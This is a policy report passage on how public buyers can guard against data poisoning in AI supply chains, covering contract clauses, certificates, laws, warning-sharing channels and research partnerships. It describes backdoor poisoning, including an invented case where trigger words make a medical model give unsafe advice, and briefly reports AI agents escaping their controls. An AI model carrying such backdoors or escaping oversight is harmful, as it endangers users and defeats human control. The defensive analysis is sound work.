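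Other organisations have similar blind spots. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Plexal, a British innovation company, and GCSCC, Oxford University's cyber security capacity centre, surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations, including government bodies, banks and defence companies. Fourteen of them (78%) said their organisation had only limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and five (28%) said their organisation had changed vendors over trust or compliance problems. This was a very small group of people who had agreed to attend a workshop on the subject, so the percentages are not estimates for the wider economy.

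The report is more useful for its list of "grey zones", where it is unclear who is responsible. One is outsourced labelling, because errors are hard to trace once a model has been trained on the labelled data. Plexal and GCSCC describe, in a case study on backdoors, how poison can enter through a training-data provider, through a published model, or during fine-tuning, when the model may already have passed its safety checks. A buyer therefore needs assurances from every firm that changed the model, including the last one.

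### How terms reach firms the buyer never meets

A government usually signs one contract, with a prime contractor, which then hires other firms. A flow-down clause requires the prime contractor to include certain terms in its subcontracts, so that those terms also bind companies the government doesn't deal with directly.

The US General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for many federal agencies, issued such a clause for language models on 28 September 2026. According to The Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), it took effect on 19 October. It covers GSA purchases in which a language model is a material feature and government data goes into the model or comes out of it. Contractors must pass certain terms on to subcontractors that handle this data, and remain responsible even when another company controls the model. GSA's February draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial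 Intelligence Systems* (2026), was broader and was meant to cover all contracts for AI capabilities.

The final clause mainly protects the data that the government puts in. Contractors may not use it to train models for other customers without permission, and they must delete it when the contract ends. The Legal 500 mentions no duty to certify that the model's training data had not been poisoned, so an agency that wants such a certificate should ask for it separately.

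Technical standards make data security terms easier to set, because a contract can require compliance with a named standard instead of listing dozens of controls. A supplier can then show the same audit report to several customers.

### Checking a supplier in order

Suppose the benefits agency wants to replace its assistant. The best bid comes from an integrator, a firm that assembles systems from other companies' parts. The integrator would fine-tune a commercial language model on 5,000 example letters from a data company with 25 writers. The agency's only contract would be with the integrator.

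**Buyers should find out who their suppliers are.** Sherman (2025) calls this "Know Your Supplier" in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, an Atlantic Council paper. He argues that most risks to AI data are ordinary security risks, for which good controls already exist. Poisoning is an exception, because encryption and access controls cannot reveal that data was bad before anyone collected it. The buyer therefore depends on its suppliers' filtering, and should know who owns them, which country they are based in and who can add to their data. If a university website offers a dataset, for instance, the buyer should ask whether the university made it or lets anyone upload files.

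Sherman borrows the idea from the checks that banks make on their customers. It works well for the data company, whose 25 writers are known by name and under contract. It works less well for a web crawl, which has millions of anonymous authors, while a bank can turn away an anonymous customer. Sherman concedes that secretive companies and datasets of unclear origin seriously complicate his proposal, but he still thinks audits and continuous monitoring can reduce the risk.

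**Ask about sources, filtering and storage.** The Australian supply-chain guidance, published in October 2025 and revised in March 2026, gives a key question for each risk. The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) suggests asking, for example, how the supplier ensures that nobody has maliciously tampered with its training data. That is a good start, but a salesperson can answer it with "we use trusted sources". The agency should follow up with questions that need a number, a name or a date:

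- Which datasets did you use, when did you collect them, and who could write to them?
- What did you screen for, how many records did you remove, and how well did the filter do on test records?
- Who can alter the stored data, and when did you last check it against a signed copy?

**Buyers need to decide what evidence to accept.** A general security certificate may be good evidence that a supplier stores data securely, but it usually does not show whether the data was already poisoned when it arrived. NSA and its partners would ideally like developers to supply evidence, such as test results, that their filtering methods work. To document sources, the Australian centre recommends requiring an AI bill of materials, the list of components described earlier.

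The agency should also check some records itself. It could pick 60 of the 5,000 letters at random and ask the supplier to provide the writer, date and original file of each within two days. If 5% of the letters had no records, the chance that all 60 had them would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 5%. The agency has to choose the letters, since a supplier would choose ones with good records.

**The agency can test only part of what it buys.** The Australian centre advises buyers to keep outside data on an isolated system, scan it there, and move it to internal systems only after it passes. The agency can do this with the letters but not with the base model's training data, and if the model runs on the developer's computers, the agency cannot examine the parameters either. It can still test the finished assistant, although a good result would not rule out a backdoor. The test can combine the agency's 200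 standard questions with a second set that it never shows the integrator, in case the integrator trains the assistant to pass the standard ones.

**The contract should set out what happens after a change or an incident.** Under the GSA clause, contractors must give 30 days' written notice of a material change, such as replacing the model. They must report an incident affecting government data within 72 hours of discovering it, send daily updates until they resolve it, and preserve evidence for 90 days. The benefits agency could copy these deadlines and use the 30 days to repeat its tests. It should also name poisoned training data as a reportable incident, because a supplier might otherwise argue that a bad source in an old web crawl did not affect the government's data.

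### Three sample clauses and how to satisfy them on paper

These clauses are written for the agency's contract with the integrator, which would have to pass them on to the data company. A lawyer would need to add definitions and remedies.

> **Source records.** For every letter used in training, the supplier will record who wrote it, when and with what tools, and who changed it afterwards. The supplier will produce, within two working days, the records for any sample the agency chooses.

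A supplier could technically comply by entering "contractor" as the writer of all 5,000 letters. The agency can prevent this by requiring a separate code for each person. The supplier could also invent the records after the agency asks for them. To catch this, the agency should compare them with records made for another purpose, such as login records or the writers' invoices. A similar check might have exposed W14's chatbot drafts.

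> **Screening.** The supplier will screen the data for poisoned records before each training run, using a written method. It will report how many records it removed, how many of the agency's test records it caught, and how many it missed.

Here a supplier could run a filter that finds only gibberish and truthfully report that it found nothing. The agency's test records should therefore include some well-written ones, and they should change each time so that the supplier can't tune the filter to them. A filter that flagged every letter would catch all the test records, so the agency should also ask how many clean letters it flagged. The test records should be harmless, and the supplier must remove them before training.

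> **Changes and incidents.** The supplier will give 30 days' notice before changing the model or its training data. It will tell the agency within 72 hours of suspecting that someone has poisoned or altered the data, and will name the affected versions.

The easiest way for a supplier to evade this clause is to call every change routine. The agency can prevent that by defining a change as any new version number or file hash, though it would then receive many trivial notices. A supplier can also delay an incident report by never finishing its investigation, so the clause starts the reporting deadline when the supplier suspects an incident. Under the GSA clause, the deadline for reporting a violation starts only when the contractor has actual knowledge of it.

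*AI Supply Chain and Security*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields, describes defence contractors that accepted earlier security terms without investing enough to understand and meet them. The Australian centre suggests writing audit rights into contracts, but these are useful only if the agency has someone with the time and skill to use them.

### "None known" and "none present"

In their May 2025 guidance, NSA and its partners ask developers of large models to certify that their training data contained no known compromised data. They advise customers to strongly consider requiring a formal certificate of this kind from anyone who supplies a dataset or model.

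A supplier that never looked for poison in its data can honestly sign a statement that there is "none known", because that wording covers only what the supplier has found, whereas "none present" describes the data itself.

Suppose 1,000 suppliers each offer one dataset, and 50 of the datasets are poisoned. All the suppliers are honest, and any that finds poison withdraws its dataset. The value of the remaining certificates depends on how well the suppliers searched:

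| Share of poisoned datasets the searches find | Suppliers that can sign "none known" | Poisoned datasets among them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (nobody looks) | 1,000 | 50 (5.0%) |
| 10% | 995 | 45 (4.5%) |
| 90% | 955 | 5 (0.5%) |

The certificate's wording is the same in every row, but the buyer's risk falls to a tenth if the supplier has searched the data well and does not fall at all if the supplier has not searched. A buyer who accepts the certificate alone also gives suppliers a reason not to search, since they would lose the sale if they found poisoned data.

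American law partly corrects this. Under the False Claims Act, a contractor that knowingly makes false claims for payment can owe three times the government's losses, and "knowingly" includes deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard. National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence in Defense Contracting* (2026) lists misrepresenting the origin or quality of training data as one way to incur this liability. A supplier that ignored a warning about a source would therefore take a serious risk by signing. But if the supplier had just bought a cheap filter, the government might struggle to prove that the supplier had deliberately avoided the truth.

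Nobody can honestly promise that data from the open web contains no poison, though the certificate the agencies want from dataset curators comes close to such a promise. If a buyer demanded one, a careful developer would refuse to sign, and the buyer might be left with less careful ones. The promise makes more sense as a way of deciding who pays for any poison. The data company could agree to cover retraining if anyone finds poison in its letters, whether or not it was at fault. With 5,000 letters by 25 known writers, it could estimate that risk and include it in the price.

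Secrecy limits the evidence a supplier can give to support a certificate. A list of data sources may reveal a developer's methods to competitors or help copyright owners sue. GSA's June draft exempted trade secrets from its documentation requirements, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). An integrator may not have the information to disclose. New Pentagon contract templates allow for this, since what a contractor can disclose depends on its place in the supply chain and its relationship with the developer (The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* (2026)).

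Those templates are also evidence that governments can get past some of this secrecy when they want to. They enforce a presidential order on the political neutrality of language models. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring 'Unbiased' AI* explains that, for riskier uses, officials may ask how a developer trained and evaluated its model, and that contractors have 15 business days to answer a written notice about a suspect output. The department could ask about poisoning in the same way.

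If a developer refuses to show its source list to customers, an independent auditor could inspect it under a confidentiality agreement. The developer could give the agency a hash of the list on the day they sign the contract. After an incident, the auditor could check whether the list included the bad source and use the hash to check whether anyone had changed the list since signing.

A statement of "none known" is still worth requiring if the certificate is dated, describes the search, and obliges the supplier to correct it after learning more. Without that duty, a certificate signed in March would still look valid after researchers exposed a problem with one of the sources in June.

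### What laws and standards require

The EU AI Act is the broadest binding law on the subject. Articles 10 and 15 apply to high-risk systems, including those that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. The benefits agency's assistant, which answers questions and drafts letters, might not count as high-risk. Under Article 10, providers must manage their data properly, including how they collect it and where it came from. Article 15 calls for measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning "where appropriate".

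Neither article applies yet. Both were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the amendment took effect on 27 July.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act, on general-purpose models, has applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. Developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must document the type and provenance of their data and how they curated it, and must give some of this information to companies that build on the model. They must also publish a summary of the training content. This summary will rarely help to trace poisoned data, because the Commission asks most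 developers to list only the top 10% of scraped domains by volume, and a small website with 250 poisoned pages would probably not appear. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless they are powerful enough to pose what the Act calls "systemic risk". The Act does not cover systems used only for defence or national security.

American defence purchases come under a different law, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), which requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a security framework for AI and to make contractors follow it through the department's purchasing rules. The framework must cover data poisoning in supply chains, and the law extends protection to the data used to develop a system. The law does not mention provenance. The Secretary must seek to consult industry and academia through a public-private partnership.

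The section sets no deadline for finishing the framework, but it requires a progress report to Congress within 180 days, by mid-June 2026. Contractors have no duties under the framework until the department changes its rules. Ferraro's *CMMC for AI* compares it to the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, the department's scheme for checking contractors' security, and Congress wants the framework built on schemes like that one. That foundation became less certain when the Pentagon suspended the scheme's second phase on 13 July 2026 to review the burden on companies, as reported in the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*.

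NIST's work is voluntary for companies. Its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, already includes one on keeping provenance records for systems and their data. In August 2025 NIST proposed control overlays, which adapt the catalogue to particular uses, for generative and predictive AI, AI agents, and AI developers. It was still drafting them in early 2026. Contracts could make the overlays binding, since Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to draw on NIST's publications where feasible.

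Britain's code of practice on AI cyber security, published in January 2025, is also voluntary, but it has the most practical advice on provenance. Under the code, developers who use public data should record at least its web address and when they obtained it. They should also publish hashes of model components and retest after major updates. The standards body ETSI turned the code into a technical specification in April 2025 and a European standard, EN 304 223, in January 2026.

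| Rule | On poisoning | On provenance | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 10 and 15 | Countermeasures where appropriate | Origin and collection of data | Binding from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Not named | Documentation and a public summary | Binding now |
| Section 1513 | A supply-chain risk the framework must cover | Not named | Binds contractors once purchasing rules change |
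| NIST overlays | Adapt general controls to attacks on AI | Build on an existing control | Voluntary |
| UK code and ETSI standard | Warn about poison in public data | Web address and time of collection | Voluntary |

Most of the binding rules are too general, or take effect too late, to determine what the agency should receive from its supplier next month. The agency would do better to copy the ETSI standard's provisions on source records into its contract, which would bind the integrator to them immediately.

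### Whether strict terms favour large suppliers

The main objection to strict terms is that they burden small firms more, because the cost of compliance depends only partly on a company's size. If audits and paperwork cost $100,000 a year, they take 20% of a $500,000 contract but only 0.2% of a $50 million one. Small firms may stop bidding, which would leave public bodies dependent on a few large developers whose data they can see least.

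PSC (2026), an association of US government contractors, made related complaints about GSA's revised draft. It wanted a phased timetable and relief from burdens it considered disproportionate. It also called the flow-down duties unworkable for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. An integrator that downloads such a model may have no contract with its developer in which to include the terms.

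One reply is to apply strict terms only where the risk justifies them. Under Section 1513, requirements should be narrowly tailored, and the Secretary must weigh the drawbacks of slowing AI development. A Senate bill introduced in September 2026, S. 5601, goes further by exempting small contracts. The Vanguard USA reports that it would cover only companies with at least $100 million in Pentagon AI contracts that either have spent $1 billion on AI research in three years or use a model from a company that has. These companies would have to report acute national security risks within 72 hours and recertify their security information every 90 days.

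Such a threshold suits a bill about spies and theft at the largest AI companies, but would be a poor model for rules on data poisoning. The firm that writes 5,000 letters for the benefits agency might earn less than $100,000, yet any one of its writers could place 200 examples in the training data, four times the hospital's planning threshold. The more a supplier could change the training data, the stricter its terms should be, whatever its size.

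Buyers can also lower suppliers' compliance costs. Congress has told the intelligence agencies to draw up model contract terms that deal with AI datasets and encourage competition, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025). Shared terms save a small firm from paying a lawyer to read a new set for every customer. GSA lets contractors use existing audits and certificates as evidence of due diligence. Freshfields says that companies that prepared early for defence security rules gained a competitive advantage. That may be true, but law firms sell compliance advice, and companies that gave up on defence work would not be counted among those that gained.

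The effect on small firms also depends on what the terms require. Requiring certificates, audits and legal guarantees favours companies with compliance departments. Requiring detailed source records can favour a small supplier, because the data company can use a spreadsheet to record who wrote each of its 5,000 letters, while a large developer cannot trace the source of trillions of words from the web. The benefits agency could therefore ask the data company for complete records and a sample check, pay for any audit itself, and require the expensive certificates only from the developer of the base model.

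## Sharing warnings between companies and government

A contract can require the hospital's contractor to report poisoned data to the hospital, but not to other organisations that use the same data. Suppose the contractor also supplied W07's writing to a public dataset, and 40 other organisations, most of which have never heard of the contractor, have trained models on that dataset.

Suppose each of the 40 has a 5% chance of noticing the problem in any month. One organisation on its own would wait 20 months on average. The chance that at least one of the 40 notices in a given month is much higher:

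1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

The average wait for the first discovery is therefore a little over a month, and the organisation that makes it can warn the other 39. This assumes that the organisations detect the poisoned data independently. If they all rely on the same tests, they may all miss it.

### What a useful warning contains

People who receive a warning need to find out whether they have the data, what it might do to a model, and how sure the sender is. The hospital's warning about the public dataset (also invented) could read:

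> Version 2.1 of the Open Triage Letters dataset (12,000 rows, released 15 June 2026) contains 70 suspect rows that are not in version 2.0. We attach their row numbers, a SHA-256 hash for each, and a hash for the whole file. One writer at a contractor supplied 240 rows, including all 70. Our model, trained on other replies by this writer, told patients with chest pain to wait if their message mentioned a car park or a pharmacy queue. Without those words, it told them to call an ambulance. We have high confidence that the 70 replies are unsafe, because two nurses read each one, and moderate confidence that the writer planted them deliberately. We have low confidence that they change other models, because we have not tested a model trained on this dataset. We suggest setting aside all 240 rows, listing the models trained on version 2.1, and testing those models with and without mentions of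 a car park or pharmacy queue. Recipients may share this warning only with their clients. We will write again by 28 September 2026, even if we have learned nothing new.

The file hash identifies the version, and the row hashes let recipients find the 70 rows after merging them into a larger dataset. A firm that has edited the rows will also need the row numbers or the original text.

Giving each claim in a warning its own confidence level is useful because the recipient may need to act on one claim and not another. For example, seventy unsafe medical replies in a dataset are worth removing even if the writer was only careless, but accusing the writer of sabotage could ruin an innocent person.

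### The JCDC playbook in order

The *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* of January 2025 contains the main US instructions for sending such a warning. CISA published it through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC), its standing partnership with companies and other governments. According to CISA, about 150 specialists helped shape the playbook in two practice exercises hosted by Microsoft and Scale AI.

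Reporting is voluntary and open to companies that supply, develop or use AI. The playbook's definition of an AI security incident includes threats to the integrity of an AI system or of the information stored on it, so tampering with training data counts.

The reporter then works through a checklist covering what happened, when and how somebody detected it, which systems it affected, what technical traces the attacker left, who the attacker might be, how serious the effects are, and what the organisation has done so far. The questions have to suit any attack on AI, so the hospital should add the dataset version and row hashes even if no question calls for them.

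Next, the reporter marks how widely recipients may share the information, using the Traffic Light Protocol, a convention that security teams use worldwide. Red limits it to the people who receive it, amber to their organisations and clients, and green to the wider security community. Clear means anyone may publish it. The hospital's warning would be amber. These markings depend on trust and have no legal force of their own.

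JCDC members send the report to their JCDC contacts, and other organisations can use CISA's public reporting channels. CISA may then check the report, compare it with others, alert likely victims, and publish an advisory without naming the reporting organisation. The playbook lists these only as actions CISA may take, so the organisation can't count on any of them.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives legal protection to companies that share defensive measures or "cyber threat indicators", which are technical details that identify an attack. A company that follows the Act's rules, including removing irrelevant personal information, is protected from lawsuits over the sharing itself. The government must keep the material out of public-records releases, and companies can exchange it without breaching antitrust law.

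It is less clear that the law covers every kind of data poisoning. Its definition of a threat requires an unauthorised effort to harm an information system or the data on it, and excludes speech that the US Constitution protects. An intruder who alters the hospital's stored rows clearly meets that definition. Someone who posts false statements on their own website for a crawler to collect hasn't broken into any system, so a cautious lawyer might hesitate over sharing a warning about that page.

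### The playbook's example of a compromised dependency

The playbook lists model poisoning and data manipulation as dangers to AI, but its worked example of a supply-chain attack is about software. PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI models, relied on a component called torchtriton. In December 2022 an attacker uploaded a malicious package with the same name to the main public store for Python software. For five days, people who installed PyTorch's test version on Linux with the standard installer got the attacker's package, which copied files and login keys from their computers.

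PyTorch's developers renamed the component, told users to uninstall the bad package, and published its hash. Their warning gave the dates, the affected version, and a way to check for the package. Users could follow it in minutes, although they also had to replace any stolen keys.

Poisoned data is harder to deal with because each recipient must also find and test the models trained on it. The 40 organisations could do the first part of the hospital's suggested action in an afternoon, but the rest might take weeks.

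### The AI-ISAC

In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) devoted to AI threats. An ISAC is a membership body through which organisations, usually in one industry, exchange warnings. The plan gave the job of setting it up to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

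Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that in February 2026 the centre was still the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue", and that the CISA official in charge of cybersecurity knew of no completion date. It does not seem to have launched since. Its remit, AI security threats, is broad enough to include poisoned data, but companies cannot send it reports until it opens.

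### ANCHOR-CI

ANCHOR-CI is a set of councils where government and the owners of critical infrastructure discuss threats. It replaced the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which did this for nearly two decades until the Secretary of Homeland Security abolished it in March 2025. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) set up ANCHOR-CI 15 months later, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. In the meantime, some industries stopped discussing sensitive matters with the government, their representatives told reporters (Smart Cities Dive).

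The new councils lack the liability protection that companies valued in the old one. Health-ISAC says this protected companies from antitrust and regulatory trouble, while FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, emphasises an exemption from rules that would have opened meetings to the public. HIPAA Journal explains that CISA also approves proposed members and can appoint more, whereas industry councils used to choose their own representatives.

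ANCHOR-CI is a council whose meetings could cover poisoned datasets, and it reaches beyond the old division into 16 sectors, according to HSToday's *ANCHOR-CI*. But a hospital with 70 bad rows of data and a list of hashes needs a desk that accepts reports at any time.

### Gold Eagle

Gold Eagle, a federal clearinghouse that the White House launched on 14 July 2026, accepts reports, but the executive order behind it may not cover poisoned data. According to the law firm Steptoe, the order tasks the clearinghouse with coordinating scans for software vulnerabilities, confirming them, and organising the distribution of patches. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* describes it more broadly as a place for sharing AI threat information, which could include poisoned data.

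CISA describes Gold Eagle just as narrowly. It sorts AI-assisted vulnerability reports and removes duplicates, and reports that qualify become cases in VINCE, CISA's existing system for telling software makers about flaws (ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*). By late October, CISA was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*.

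These descriptions do not cover reports on data integrity. Gold Eagle handles flaws like the one that let a malicious dataset take over Hugging Face's servers in the July break-in. If the intruders had instead used a stolen password to alter a dataset, there would have been no faulty code to patch.

When Gold Eagle launched, the administration had not explained who would run it from day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). Experts interviewed by Geller (2026) in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* called the government's promises overblown but thought the programme could help organisations decide what to patch first.

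### Two private channels and a coming duty to report

MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, opened an AI incident-sharing scheme in October 2024. Anyone can report an incident, and organisations that contribute can apply to receive anonymised reports from others. MITRE also maintains ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems that includes data poisoning.

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body for the largest AI developers. In March 2025 its members, then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities in their most advanced models. A hospital can't join, but a warning about a poisoned web crawl would help these companies most, because they train on the most web data.

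| Channel | Who can take part | Reports of poisoned data | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| CISA, under the playbook | Any organisation | Yes, as an AI incident | Open, but its legal protection expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress acts |
| AI-ISAC | Undecided | Probably within its remit | No launch reported |
| ANCHOR-CI | Council members approved by CISA | Members can discuss them | Established in mid-2026 |
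| Gold Eagle | Agencies, AI developers and infrastructure companies | No, software vulnerabilities only | Receiving reports since July 2026 |
| MITRE's scheme | Anyone can submit, approved contributors receive | Yes | Launched in October 2024 |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Probably, if they threaten advanced models | Sharing agreement since March 2025 |

A CISA rule, likely to take effect in early 2027, will require many companies in critical sectors to report substantial cyber incidents within 72 hours, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion*. The definition of an incident includes harm to the integrity of information "without lawful authority". An intruder's changes to thousands of the hospital's training rows might meet that definition. What W07 did probably would not, since the contractor hired him to write the replies. Reporting an incident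 to CISA also doesn't warn anyone else until CISA passes the report on.

### Why companies keep quiet, and what might change that

Legal exposure is the most common complaint. The 2015 law protects organizations from liability for sharing a warning, but not for the failure the warning describes, so a patient who received dangerous advice could still sue the hospital. The law is also close to expiring. It first lapsed in September 2025, when some companies said they would continue sharing and others would not commit (FDD (2026)). Congress has since passed short extensions, the latest running to 11 December 2026.

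The House of Representatives has voted to extend the cyber information-sharing law to 2035 and add a definition of AI, as part of the annual defence bill (MeriTalk, *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*). In the Senate, Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, 2026, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*). Senators were still negotiating the defence bill on 3 December (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*).

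If the law lapses again, companies can still share warnings under confidentiality agreements, such as those between ISAC members, but without the statutory protection. A warning limited to hashes, versions and test results would also give an opponent in court less to use than a full account of the incident.

Companies also worry about commercial secrecy, because a warning can reveal what data a company trains on, that its checks failed, and who its customers are. This problem is acute for banks with Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that exists to share findings across government. American Banker's *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub* explains that the Treasury helps run the clearinghouse but has also promised banks to keep their scan results private and away from regulators.

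Warnings about data are easier to share confidentially than warnings about software flaws. If a hospital shares hashes of suspect files, each recipient can compare them with its own files without telling anyone whether it found a match. An information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) can pass on the warning without naming the hospital. Recipients have less reason to trust an anonymous warning, so it should include a test they can repeat.

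Having so many channels is also a problem, because a small security team can't file six versions of the same report. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's centre, argues in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* that the government should use existing ISACs for AI threats. It has an interest in saying so, but the proposal makes sense for the hospital, which could join the health sector's centre today. A new AI centre would be better at spotting one poisoned dataset that affects hospitals, banks and power companies at once. Until it exists, the hospital should first tell the dataset's curator, since only the curator can correct the published version, and then send the same text to Health-ISAC and CISA.

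Government priorities can change before companies have had time to build trust. CISA lost about a third of its staff after January 2025. It has since hired more than 200 people and expects to hire over 400 more, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Is Rebuilding US Cyber Defences After More Than 1,000 Staff Left*. But Geller (2026) reports in *As the White House touts its AI task force* that the administration left CISA out of public discussions of the new task force, a group of presidential advisers. Experts told him that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA. Companies can depend less on any one agency by also keeping private channels open.

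A warning may also help attackers. Anyone who learns that the words "car park" trigger bad advice can use them on any unfixed model, and the original attacker learns that someone has found the poison. The usual response is to release information in stages. The hospital could first send the trigger words to the curator and known users, then publish only the version and row hashes, and add the rest once most users have had time to test their models. If the dataset is public, a determined reader can still use the hashes to find the rows and study them, so a staged release slows attackers but does not keep the trigger secret.

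Attackers can also send false warnings to make people delete good data, or poison the shared information itself. ATLAS records a case in which McAfee researchers noticed a surge of samples from one ransomware family on a malware-sharing site. Someone had used a tool to generate variants of one original file. Some of the variants could not run, but security software still classified them as that ransomware. The people who run warning channels therefore need to check evidence before passing it on, even though that slows urgent warnings.

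### Warnings that led to action

Some warnings about public datasets have worked. After Carlini and colleagues warned curators about expired domains, the curators of six image datasets published hashes of their pictures, though the warning was about a weakness rather than an actual attack.

A closer parallel to a warning about poisoned data came in December 2023, when the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the LAION-5B dataset contained links to child sexual abuse material. The curators withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, published a new version without 2,236 suspect links. They identified these using lists of links and image hashes from child-protection organisations and the Stanford researchers. Hashes let them find known images without looking at them. But the repair took eight months, and the curators could not recall copies that people had already downloaded or models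 already trained on them.

Evidence from AI companies is mixed. CNAS (2026), another Washington think tank, argues for sharing and cites an AI-driven hacking campaign that Anthropic detected through its own monitoring. The example shows that a company may see an attack before the government does, but not that a shared warning stopped one. According to Channel NewsAsia's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*, OpenAI and other developers took weeks or months to disclose several incidents in which AI agents escaped their controls, and sometimes did so only after independent researchers had found them. When the task force met on 12 November 2026, it discussed national standards for reporting such incidents and ways for infrastructure companies to come forward without fear of legal consequences.

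There appears to be no public case in which one company reported poisoned training data through CISA, MITRE or the Frontier Model Forum and others removed it as a result. Successful warnings may have stayed confidential, since these organisations promise discretion. CISA could partly show whether such warnings work, without naming anyone, by publishing each year how many reports of poisoned data it received, how many organisations it warned, and how many of them found the data in their systems.

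## Running joint research and shared data platforms

Organisations that only exchange warnings keep their data and systems separate. In closer partnerships, governments and companies run experiments together or pool data and computing on one platform, where each partner depends on the others' security.

### Three research partnerships

The study by Souly and colleagues that found 250 documents enough for a simple backdoor had four core contributors: two from the UK AI Security Institute, one from Anthropic and one from the Alan Turing Institute. The team trained its own models or used ones that anyone could download or reach through a public service, so Anthropic did not have to show its partners a commercial model or its training data.

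Even experiments on fairly small models take a lot of computing. Training needs about six arithmetic operations per parameter for each token, so one run of the largest model took roughly:

6 × 13 billion × 260 billion ≈ 2 × 10²² operations

By the same rule, all 72 models together took about 2.5 × 10²³ operations. A modern AI chip performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 175,000 hours, which would cost about $350,000 at $2 an hour. That is a lot of money for most university groups, though not for a large developer. It is unclear how the partners split the cost.

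They published the result even though it was awkward for the whole AI industry. That is encouraging, but outsiders would probably never know if a partner had blocked some other paper.

The US government funded TrojAI, its programme on backdoors, and set the task. Teams from the company Peraton and the institute SRI International were among those that built detectors, while the testers came from NIST, two universities' research centres and Sandia National Laboratories. Having separate testers made it harder for a team to overstate how well its own detector worked. The programme also released datasets and ran a public leaderboard, although Reese and colleagues admit that they had hoped more outside researchers would take part.

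TrojAI's weakness was its limited access to current models. Its work on large language models could not begin until Meta released LLaMA to researchers in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT appeared. If a model developer had been a partner, it might have provided a model sooner, but the testers would then have depended on a company whose products they were judging.

Britain's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), launched in November 2024, is a network of partners that runs many projects. The government put in £8.22 million and invited industry to add more, according to UKAuthority's *Government sets up Laboratory for AI Security Research*. LASR's *Mitigating AI Security Risks to Support National Security and Economic Growth* describes the partners' roles. Oxford studies supply-chain risks, the Turing Institute does research for national security, Queen's University Belfast works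 on AI in cyber security, and Plexal brings in companies.

LASR's most visible results so far are its programmes for small firms and doctoral students. In 2025 it ran a scheme for small firms with AI security products, and Plexal's *LASR reveals AI supply chain security startups* announced a group of startups working on supply chains. The University of Oxford planned a first cohort of ten doctoral students. A British doctorate usually takes three or four years, so most of their findings are probably still to come. Plexal and Oxford's cyber security centre also published the survey of 18 people described earlier.

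| | 250-document study | TrojAI | LASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Split unclear | US government | UK government, with industry invited to add money |
| Who supplies models and data | The researchers, mostly from public sources | The testers | Depends on the project |
| Who may publish | All three partners shared authorship | Public report, datasets and leaderboard | Terms unclear |
| What came out | Evidence on how much poison an attack needs | Detectors and collections of test models | Support for small firms, doctoral places and a survey |

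A public body should agree on publication terms before it joins a research project with a company. The terms could give the company 60 days to fix any fault the research finds and to remove trade secrets from the paper, but no power to block publication. If the partners also announce their planned experiments at the start, outsiders can see which results were never published.

### What the Genesis order requires

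An executive order launched the much larger US Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. The Department of Energy (DOE), which oversees 17 national laboratories, leads it. DOE must build a platform where scientists and AI agents can use federal datasets and data from universities and approved companies.

The White House order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) gave DOE 120 days, until 24 March 2026, to choose the first datasets and models and arrange metadata and "provenance tracking" for them. By the same date, DOE had to plan how to add outside data, with cybersecurity measures that matched the risk. The order also requires DOE to apply "the highest standards of vetting and authorization" to users and partners, and "uniform and stringent" data rules to those outside government, but it sets no deadline for either.

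It does not define provenance tracking or mention data poisoning. DOE must report to the President every year on the platform's status, research results and partnerships, but the required topics do not include security incidents or the share of data with a known origin. Other agencies are only "encouraged" to adopt suitable security measures. That gap has mattered more since 20 agencies joined the mission in July 2026.

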